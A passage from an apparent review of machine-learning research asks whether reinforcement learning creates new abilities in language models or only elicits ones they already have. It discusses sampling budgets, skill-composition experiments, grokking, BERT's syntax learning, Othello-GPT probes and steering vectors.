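In the fourth case, the starting model gives the behaviour a probability of exactly zero. The formula multiplies the old probability by the reward factor, so the new probability is also zero, however large the reward. Teaching the model this behaviour requires new information, such as examples from outside.

### Why the budget draws the line

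The fourth situation would give a clean boundary between elicitation and creation if it ever occurred, but a language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Its last step, the softmax, turns a score zᵢ for each possible token into a probability:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model computes the probability of each token with an exponential, which is always positive, so every token, and every string of tokens, gets some probability. With unlimited tries, the base model would therefore solve every problem whose solution is short enough for it to write. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's "capability boundary" as the problems it could solve under unlimited sampling. Taken literally, this definition means that reinforcement learning can't add any problems to the boundary. Their experiment instead measures which problems the agent solves in 64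 tries.

The way people sample from a model can reduce a solution's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, enough to make up 95 per cent of the total probability, and discards the rest. If a solution needs a discarded token, the model will never produce it, however many tries it gets. Sampling from all the tokens could still produce it. The sampling method is therefore part of the budget, along with the number of tries and, for agents, the number of rounds.

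In the worked case, the model gives the correct answer once in 10,000 tries before training, and it is the model's most common answer afterwards. A researcher who makes 1,024 tries before training has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the correct answer. If she doesn't see it, she will report that training created an ability. A colleague who makes 100,000 tries would almost certainly see it, and would report that training elicited an ability the model already had. They agree about the model and the training, and reach different conclusions only because they made different numbers of tries. Harding and Sharadin's account would support the first researcher's conclusion for a different reason, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries isn't reliable enough to have the capability in their sense.

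Once the number of attempts is fixed, the disagreement is about facts that anyone can check by running the base model, say, 1,024 times on a stated problem with stated settings. If it fails every time, its chance of success per try is very probably below 0.3 per cent, though the test can't show how far below. For an open mathematical problem with a program that checks proofs, the sensible limit is the number of attempts someone will pay for. Training that raises the chance of a valid proof from one in a billion to one in a thousand has only reweighted what the model could already write, but a mathematician with money for 10,000 attempts would almost certainly fail to get a proof before the training and almost certainly get one after it.

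## Experiments in which the parts are known

When a chatbot solves a mathematics problem, outsiders can seldom tell which parts of the solution were in its training data. Researchers get around this by inventing tasks. They choose which atomic skills (the single-step operations that make up longer tasks) a model learns, and test it on combinations they left out of training. If the operations exist only in the experiment, the pretraining text can't have included the answers.

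Most of these experiments start from an existing model, so the researchers control the invented skills but not what the model had already learned about combining things in general. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this problem by using an artificial grammar of rewriting rules, for which they also know the pretraining data.

### Too many combinations to memorise

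Suppose a language model has learned 1,000 skills, and a task can call for any five of them. The number of possible sets is

$$\binom{1000}{5}=\frac{1000\times 999\times 998\times 997\times 996}{5\times 4\times 3\times 2\times 1}\approx 8.25\ \text{trillion}$$

Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which is less than one token for each set. Even if every 50 tokens showed a different set of five skills, the text would cover only about 1.4 per cent of the sets. A model that can handle sets picked at random must therefore be doing something other than recalling examples of each one. Arora and Goyal connected this idea with scaling in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), arguing that larger models should be able to combine more skills, with the number rising gradually.

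Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this argument in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, from rhetorical devices to common-sense physics, and drew several at random along with a topic. The model had to write a few sentences on the topic that used all the skills, and another model graded them. GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model struggled with three. Both models are now old, but the result was early evidence against the view that language models only repeat passages from their training text.

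The actual test has far fewer combinations than the round figures suggest. A list of 101 skills gives about 79 million sets of five, or 7.9 billion with a choice of 100 topics. A web-sized text has room for that many short passages, so counting alone doesn't rule out memorisation. To rule it out, one must also assume, plausibly, that very few passages on the web combine five of the listed skills on a given topic. Counting doesn't rule out memorisation of smaller combinations either, since even 1,000 skills make only 499,500 pairs, and a model could have trained on every one.

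Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, asked whether a weaker model could learn to combine skills. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on about 14,000 passages by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The single-skill passages covered the whole list, but the combinations used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The test then asked for combinations of the other 48, such as logic and common sense:

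| Fine-tuned on passages with | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no fine-tuning) | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| One skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the score on single skills but left the score on combining three almost unchanged. Training on combinations of other skills raised the three-skill score to 37 per cent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a "meta-skill" of combining. GPT-4 wrote the training passages and graded the results, so it might have favoured a model that imitated it, but the findings held when Claude 3 Opus did the grading. The gains were small for combinations of more than three skills, and with five the model succeeded only 2 per cent of the time.

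### Parts without the whole

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested language models on tasks that break down into many small steps, such as multiplying whole numbers. The models could often do the individual steps but struggled to combine them. This doesn't contradict Skill-Mix, because a short passage can show five skills side by side, whereas each step of a long multiplication depends on earlier steps, so small errors add up.

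Accumulated errors can't explain failures on tasks with only two parts. *OMEGA* (2025), a later study that Dziri co-authored, used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that combined two skills.

Showing a model the parts in its prompt can even make it worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a star to mean "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign to mean "swap the two words". With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". They gave twelve models examples of each operation and of the two together. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the separate operations usually lowered the score. The models tended to match the question to one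 kind of example and perform only that operation. Nine of the twelve models date from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found the same difficulty with facts about invented people. Their model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, learned some facts through fine-tuning and read others in the prompt. One question is about the occupation of the business partner of a publication's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model must recall her partner from training. After fine-tuning on either kind of fact alone, the model scored above 93 per cent on familiar kinds of question about such facts. But after training on both kinds separately, it correctly answered only 35 per cent of the questions that combined the two.

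### Rewarding combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can supply what is missing. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 deletes adjacent repeats, turning "aabc" into "abc", and func_15 puts brackets around every character. They first gave an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters the definitions and had it solve problems that each used one function. They then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorise what each name meant.

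The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, showing it only the functions' names and rewarding it for the right final string. They used some of the functions for this training and tested the model on the others. Training on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90 per cent, but accuracy stayed below 25 per cent on pairs and close to zero on longer chains. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5 to about 30 per cent, and on chains of four from 1 to 15 per cent, although the model had never trained on chains of either length. When the model was instead fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same pairs, it never got more than 2.6 per cent of the three-function chains right.

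Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model a new skill. They think base models caught up in Yue and colleagues' experiments because the base models could already solve the problems used there. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024 tries.

A lead that widens with more tries is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can still disappear with enough tries. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 100,000 to 4 per cent, the gap is 4 points with one try and 99 points with 1,024, but it disappears by a million. Yuan and colleagues chose about 1,000 tries as a practical budget and found that learning to combine let the model solve longer chains within that budget.

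On chains of three, more than half of the earlier model's answers ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After training on pairs, no answer ignored it, and most of the remaining mistakes were slips in applying a single function. The model may have learned to combine functions. Or fine-tuning on single functions may have given it a habit of applying one function and stopping, which reinforcement learning then broke. On Harding and Sharadin's account, an answer that ignores the nesting isn't an attempt at the task, so the training would mostly have changed how often the model tried. One way to test these explanations would be to give the original Llama model the definitions of three functions and see whether it can apply them in order.

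Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model has learned beforehand. They trained several versions of their model on the same 12,800 mixed questions. The version that had already learned to use both remembered facts and facts in the prompt nearly doubled its score, while versions that had learned only one of these improved much less. With 512 tries per question, the version with both skills still scored well above its level before reinforcement learning.

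They also fine-tuned a version directly on mixed questions. It got 90 per cent right on questions that followed a familiar pattern, such as asking for the occupation of someone's business partner, but only 18 per cent on questions involving a relation that no training question had used. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to this version, and the model from before that training matched it when given about 32 tries. By the usual pass@k test, reinforcement learning thus created an ability in one model and only elicited it in another.

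However, the model with both skills improved significantly after training on just 50 mixed questions, whether by reinforcement learning or by ordinary fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that combining known skills takes little training, but it also suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to combine them.

Results from later experiments conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of combination. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five small algebra problems helped only if the model had first been fine-tuned on some two-part chains. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan's. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning alone got less than 3 per cent right on chains of four string functions. A model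 that first trained on worked examples of combinations started at about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50.

The results may be consistent, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could already solve given enough tries. The other two experiments started with longer chains, where an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. Li and Liu's account predicts this pattern. Worked examples of short combinations make the first successes common enough for reinforcement learning to build on. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 of Yuan's functions to study which worked examples and rewarded problems work best together.

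### Longer chains and new shapes

A model might solve a longer problem just by repeating a familiar step more often. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates this from arranging known steps in a new way. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

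Researchers trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 tries, the smallest model then solved 68 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 per cent of six-number ones. To test new arrangements, the researchers removed from the training set every puzzle based on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. The model still learned to use the pattern, first in three-number puzzles and later in the extensions.

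The pattern was new relative to the reinforcement learning but not relative to pretraining. Before the reinforcement learning, the model could already write expressions of this shape, but it very rarely did so in the puzzles where they were needed, even with hundreds of times the usual number of samples. It mainly learned when to use the pattern. Knowing when to use a rule is a large part of mathematical skill, since a student who knows every rule of algebra may still not see which one to apply.

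Some arrangements remained harder than others of the same length. The hardest were those like A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write "A divided by" before it has worked out the rest. When the smallest model's answer divided one number by an expression with three, it was right 61 per cent of the time. It was right 77 per cent of the time when the three-number expression came first, and 88 per cent when there were two numbers on each side. So if combining is a skill, a model can have it in part. Park and colleagues found a different order of difficulty when they used supervised fine-tuning, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine the order.

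### Five steps, two verdicts

Wang and colleagues' invented algebras offer the clearest case of a new ability built from better parts. Their training used only single operations, so any improvement on chains had to come from somewhere other than practice with chains. They explain it with an example. Suppose a problem has five steps, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3. If mistakes are independent, its chance of solving the problem on one try is

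$$0.3^5\approx 0.0024$$

Training that raises each step to 0.7 changes this to

$$0.7^5\approx 0.168$$

Wang and colleagues class a model as incapable of a problem if its chance of solving it is below 0.023 per try, because a model that fails 128 times in a row very probably has a chance of success below 3/128. They class a model as capable if its chance is at least 0.125, which means an average of at least one success in eight tries. They class anything in between as transitional. On this scale, the model goes from incapable to capable.

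The paper states that a chance of 0.0024 results in no successes in 128 tries. By its own formula, this isn't so:

$$1-(1-0.0024)^{128}\approx 0.27$$

| Tries | Each step right with probability 0.3 | Each step right with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.9% | 77% |
| 128 | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 91% | Almost 100% |

Here too, whether the ability looks new depends on how many tries the model is given. Someone who gives it eight will see a new ability, while someone who gives it a thousand will see an old one that now takes fewer tries.

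Whether a model counts as capable also depends on how much of the chain one looks at. A model that gets single steps right 30 per cent of the time counts as capable of one step. The same model is transitional for two steps, where its chance of success is 9 per cent, and for three, where it is 2.7 per cent. At four steps its chance is 0.8 per cent, and it counts as incapable. Likewise, training has little more than doubled the accuracy of each step but has made success on the whole chain 69 times as likely, so an observer who looks only at the chain will report that something new has appeared, while one who looks at the steps will report an improvement.

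In the experiment, 22.6 per cent of the problems that a model had never solved in 128 tries passed the threshold of one in eight after training, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent. This is a large and useful change, but some of the "impossible" problems, like the one in the example, may have been solvable within 1,000 tries before training. Part of the gain may also have come from learning the required answer format, since the test accepted no other and rewards on the single operations rose sharply from near zero. Some models also got worse at operations they had previously done well.

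### Is combining a skill of its own?

If a model needed no extra skill to combine its parts, its success on the whole should be roughly the product of its successes on the parts. Two of the experiments allow a comparison after training on single parts only:

| Task | Success on one part | Product | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two string functions (Yuan) | About 90% | 81% | Under 25% |
| Three string functions (Yuan) | About 90% | 73% | Near zero |
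| Passage with two skills (Zhao) | 87% | 76% | 43% |
| Passage with three skills (Zhao) | 87% | 66% | 5% |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a passage with three skills has to fit into two sentences, and one function may pass the next a longer string than it would get on its own. But the shortfalls are so large that these complications are unlikely to explain them all. In both cases, training on combinations removed much of the shortfall, even for parts that had never appeared together.

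Wang and colleagues got a different result. They measured each step using the intermediate values that occur in the actual chain, and found that the product of the step scores correlated with success on the chain at between 0.69 and 0.96. This suggests that better steps explain most of the improvement, though a correlation doesn't prove that the product equals the success rate. Their chains repeat one operation along a row of elements, much as an ordinary sum does, and the models had probably already learned to work through such expressions. Yuan's nested functions don't resemble anything so familiar, and the model had to recall their definitions from meaningless names. A model may therefore need to learn how to combine steps in some settings but not in others.

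The best evidence that a skill is general is that it transfers between tasks. Yuan and colleagues taught a Llama model the basics of both the string functions and Countdown, then used reinforcement learning only on the strings. The model's score on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from about 17 to 35 per cent when this training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20 per cent when it used single functions. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

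Yuan and colleagues cite the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people acquire new skills by combining old ones until the combination becomes automatic. A learner driver may be able to steer, change gear and use the clutch separately, but nobody would say that she can drive yet. In this ordinary sense, a model that can apply each function but fails at every chain of functions lacks a skill, and it gains that skill when it learns to apply the functions in order.

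It is less clear that the skill was new to the model as a whole. Llama models can write out solutions to ordinary mathematics problems in several steps, so the model in Yuan's experiment had presumably carried out steps in order many times before it was given the invented functions. The transfer to Countdown could mean that the model had learned a general way of combining steps. It could also mean that fine-tuning on single functions had weakened a general tendency to finish every step, and that reinforcement learning restored it. Both explanations predict higher scores on both tasks. To choose between them, researchers would have to test the model before that fine-tuning, or examine whether reinforcement learning built a new mechanism inside the network or reactivated an old one.

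## What changes inside the network

Models can get the same score in different ways. One may have stored the answers, another may use many rules of thumb that each cover a few cases, and a third may use one general method. Researchers can sometimes tell which by examining a model's activations and parameters. They can also investigate whether training built a new mechanism or made the model use one it already had.

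Researchers have three main tools for studying what changes inside a network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the position of a game piece, from the network's activations. In an ablation, researchers delete part of the network's computation and see which answers get worse. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Probes alone give the weakest evidence, because a network may hold information it never uses.

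### How one network does clock arithmetic

The best-understood example is the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed success in 2022 and named it grokking.

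The finished network adds by turning numbers into angles. Moving round a clock face with 113 marks takes care of subtracting 113, because the hand passes the top and starts again. The network works with the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\,\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

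Here α and β are the angles for the two numbers, a and b. Each angle is the number multiplied by w_k, which is 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many marks the hand moves for each unit. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, the right answer to 100 plus 50, which is 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5, 38 scores about −2, and no wrong answer scores above 2.6. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to reading several circles that spin at different speeds. The faster circles have sharper peaks,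 but each has more than one.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The network scored 113 candidate answers for each of 12,769 questions, giving about 1.4 million scores. A formula with only five adjustable numbers explained 95 per cent of the variation in them. Of the 512 neurons in the main layer, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else from the output reduced it by 70 per cent.

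The deletions are stronger evidence than the good fit, because a formula can fit well even if the network uses a different method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested the formula for the clock method on artificial scores from a rival method, nicknamed "pizza", that also uses periodic functions. With a modulus of 31, the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation in those scores.

Other networks have learned much the same method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result for 113 and described it in the more general language of group theory. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network learned to add numbers presented as images, also by combining periodic features using trigonometric identities.

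Ten internal quantities, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, predict the network's answers almost completely. Krakauer and colleagues require this kind of coarse-grained description before they call an ability emergent. The result also counts against Havlík's claim that nobody could deduce how a network generalises from a detailed account of its neurons, at least for a network with one layer and one task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits (groups of connected parts that perform a computation) to do much harder tasks.

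### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back through the checkpoints and look for them using two measures. The restricted loss measured how well the network did when only those frequencies were kept in its output. The excluded loss measured how well it did on its training pairs when those frequencies were removed. Removing them would barely affect a network that had memorised the pairs, but one that relied on the clock method would do much worse.

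| Passes through the training data | What happens inside | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs. | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The clock method forms and gradually takes over from memory. | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network loses its memorised answers. | Jumps to nearly 100 per cent |

The jump comes at the end because, on unseen pairs, the memorised answers interfere with the clock method until weight decay removes them. Weight decay is a standard setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, in which weight decay favours the general circuit because it can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

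The ability appeared in tests on unseen pairs after about 10,000 passes, but the restricted loss showed that it had been forming for thousands of passes before that. Both descriptions of the run are correct, and a low score at pass 9,000 would have been poor evidence that the network had no general method.

Yet the internal measures were no use as a forecast, because nobody knew which five frequencies to look for until training was over. Nanda and colleagues say that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, takes up that problem by training networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitting a formula for T, the time until generalisation begins:

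$$T\propto\frac{1}{D^{2.04}\;\lambda^{0.64}\;\eta^{0.5}\;H^{0.27}}$$

H is the width of the network, D the amount of data, η the learning rate (the size of each update) and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data makes the jump come about four times sooner, and doubling the width only about 1.2 times sooner. The formula explains 73 per cent of the variation in timing, so it predicts the timing only roughly. It also depends on having already observed many similar networks grok.

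The delay isn't necessary for learning to add, either. When networks have enough training data, their errors on training pairs and unseen pairs fall at the same time. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks generalise sooner on addition modulo 113 if their design already suits numbers arranged on a circle. The length of the delay can therefore depend on the amount of training data and the network's design, neither of which has any bearing on whether the ability is new.

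Some researchers still describe grokking as a phase transition, like the freezing of water. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) studied how bursts of change spread through the gradients, which are the corrections that training computes for each parameter. Across eight sizes of network, a measure of this spread crossed a critical value just as generalisation began. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues, because one quantity can change abruptly while another changes smoothly in the same run. A claim that "the network changed suddenly" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity changed.

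### Measuring the network's complexity

A general rule for the clock table takes far fewer bits to store than a list of its answers, so a network that switches from the list to the rule should become simpler. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tested this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) with networks that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113.

Compressing a network's parameter file directly reveals almost nothing about the network's complexity, because most of the file is random detail left over from the starting values and from training. DeMoss and colleagues first simplified each network by rounding its parameters and replacing its large tables of numbers with simpler approximations, as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount. They then compressed the result with the ordinary program bzip2. The size of the compressed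 file is an upper limit on the network's complexity.

Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to succeed on unseen pairs. Networks without weight decay or similar pressure stayed complex and never generalised. The result fits the compression argument well, but the main experiments also used a training penalty that pushes networks towards the same kind of simplicity the researchers measured. In networks with only weight decay, a cruder measure based on rounding alone did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction. Even the simplest networks were too complex for the standard formula to guarantee anything about their accuracy on unseen pairs.

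*Grokking as Compression* (2023) used a different measure of complexity and also found that it fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. On one task, however, the measure briefly rose again after the network generalised. Falling complexity is evidence that a network is replacing memorised answers with a rule, but it doesn't show what the rule is.

### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar changes in BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT has attention heads, components that determine which other words the network draws on when it processes a given word. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as those between verbs and their objects or between nouns and their adjectives. The researchers call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

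The researchers trained BERT from scratch with three random seeds and followed the pattern through training. Unlike the change inside the clock arithmetic network, the pattern appeared abruptly, between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, as the loss dropped steeply. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

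The order of events suggests that the attention pattern made the grammatical abilities possible, but both could have had a common cause. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalized attention heads for linking grammatically related words. A model trained with this penalty throughout never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. This is much stronger evidence than the timing alone, but almost any way of handling grammar would need to connect related words, so the penalty may have blocked other methods as well as the one BERT normally learns.

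Encouraging the pattern throughout training helped at first but made the final model worse. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The pattern seems to compete with some other useful way of predicting words. Unlike in the clock networks, complexity rose between the appearance of the pattern and the improvement in grammar, so a drop in complexity is not a general sign that a model is acquiring an ability.

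Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a sudden change in a much smaller model, which had 3.6 million parameters and learned to produce the text of Shakespeare one character at a time. Between epochs 230 and 250 (an epoch is nominally one pass through the training text), the average length of its correctly spelled words began to rise sharply, from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curve showed neither change, and the pattern recurred with five random seeds.

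Hong and Hong argue that all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change, because several continuous statistics shifted at once. But they calculated all of these statistics after sorting the output into correct and incorrect words, and a word counted as correct only if every character was right. If the chance of getting each character right rises smoothly, longer words will become common rather quickly, for the same reason that five-digit answers do. The study also covers only one design and one small text. As Hong and Hong acknowledge, it measures only the model's output, so it shows a rapid change in what the model wrote but not whether anything inside the model reorganised.

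### Does Othello-GPT know the board?

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A new disc turns over any straight line of enemy discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and every move must turn over at least one. Othello-GPT, a network with 25 million parameters, learned to predict which moves are legal by training on lists of moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. It could have learned to keep track of the board, or only which moves tend to follow which.

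In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Complicated probes were right 88 to 98 per cent of the time, but simple linear ones, which add up weighted activations, were right only 76 to 79 per cent of the time. This left some doubt about whether the network represented the board, because a complicated probe might compute part of the position itself.

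*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, because it predicts the moves of both players in turn. The earlier probes had tested for disc colour instead. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was highly accurate by the fourth layer.

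The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe classified a disc as belonging to the other player. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. This is the most important result in the dispute because it shows that the network uses the information about the board as well as storing it.

A probe can still score well when the network doesn't compute which discs have flipped. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied and who placed each disc, which is enough to get much of the board right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how accurately one can predict the board while ignoring flips. The linear probe for black and white was about 74 per cent accurate, which is worse than this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent, achieving 92 per cent of the possible improvement over the baseline.

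The finding also holds in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on an Othello network with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

Most critics now accept that the network represents the board, but they dispute how it works out what is on the board. It may use a general procedure for turning discs over, or a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules such as "if a player has just placed a disc here, the next two squares hold the opponent's discs, and the square after that holds the player's own, turn those two over". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow such rules.

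A bag of heuristics would be less impressive than a general procedure, but it wouldn't be a list of memorised games. A move can capture a line in only 960 ways, counting every playable square, direction and number of discs turned over. A network with one rule for each could follow any game perfectly, including games nobody has played. The rules would also produce an accurate picture of the board, so a network could have both a board representation and a bag of heuristics.

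The dispute is partly about words, since someone could reasonably call either mechanism a "world model", but the two readings also predict different mistakes. If the network learned each rule separately, it should do worst on captures that were rare in training, such as a line of six discs along an edge. If it learned a general procedure, it should handle those about as well as common ones.

### What post-training adds

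Othello-GPT started from random parameters, so training must have built whatever mechanism it has. Post-training starts with a model that already contains many mechanisms. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether post-training adds new ones. It compares nine base models with "thinking" versions, which developers had trained to write out long solutions before answering.

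The researchers first sorted the sentences in each thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 types by their activations. The types correspond to operations such as checking a result, going back to an earlier step or setting a smaller goal. For each type, they found a steering vector, a fixed pattern that makes the base model perform that operation when added to its activations. Then they let the base model solve problems with the thinking model running alongside. Wherever the two models would have chosen different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add.

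The same 32-billion-parameter base model was the starting point for three thinking models. On a set of 500 competition problems, the results were:

| How developers trained the thinking model | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Thinking model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's solutions | 61% | 66% | 98% | 15% |
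| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 61% | 66% | 98% | 14% |

Steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for those fine-tuned on another model's solutions, averaged over all model sizes and three sets of problems. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions adds new ones. This agrees with the pass@k results for mathematics, where base models often caught up with versions trained by reinforcement learning but not with a distilled one.

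Their control experiments show that the choice of vectors matters. When they picked the type of operation at random, steering closed between 20 and 28 per cent of the gap, down from about 77 per cent. Steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did with no steering.

The conclusion is less secure than the percentages make it look, because a fully trained thinking model also processed the text and selected when to steer the base model. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens can't convey enough information to give away the answers. But each choice among 15 vectors can carry about 4 bits, so 50 interventions in a 500-token solution could carry around 200 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. Nothing suggests that the vectors passed on answers in this way, but the thinking model may have contributed information about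 the particular problem, such as that a step was wrong, and not only a general habit of checking. The low figure for fine-tuned models is also uncertain, since better vectors might have closed more of their gap.

Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided the first problem by using the same steering pattern for every question, so the pattern can't contain hints about any particular question. Their "Master Key" method runs one model in two conditions, for example with and without a request to reason step by step, and averages the difference in its activations over a small set of questions to get the pattern. A linear formula translates the pattern for a second model, and the researchers add the result to that model's activations while it answers. They don't train either model, and they need no correct answers to extract or translate the pattern.

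The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 got 8.0 per cent of a set of competition problems right when asked only for the answer. With a pattern from the 14-billion-parameter version, it got 20.1 per cent, slightly more than the 17.9 per cent it got when asked to reason step by step. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model improved from 3.0 to 60.1 per cent on school mathematics with a pattern from a Gemma model less than a quarter of its size. With a pattern from the larger model, the smaller one improved only from 5.8 to 9.5 per cent. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help much either, which suggests that it had little ability for either method to bring out.

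The researchers also transferred the difference between a base model and its post-trained version. A pattern from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised the 14-billion-parameter base model's score on one mathematics test from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent. This gain of ten points is better evidence than the comparison with the larger model's own post-trained version, which scored 67.8 per cent. Something was probably holding that version back, because the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.6 per cent on the same test. The same kind of transfer from the larger model to the smaller one lowered the smaller model's score from 52.3 to 49.5 per cent, although a pattern based on examples from the test itself raised it to 58.9.

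A successful transfer is good evidence that the second model already had most of what it needed, because it could hardly learn mathematics from one fixed pattern. A failed transfer is much less informative, because the ability may be missing or the translation between the two models may be poor.

### Circuits, links and triggers

Training can change a network in at least three ways that might count as a new capability. It can build a new circuit, connect existing ones, or change when the network uses them.

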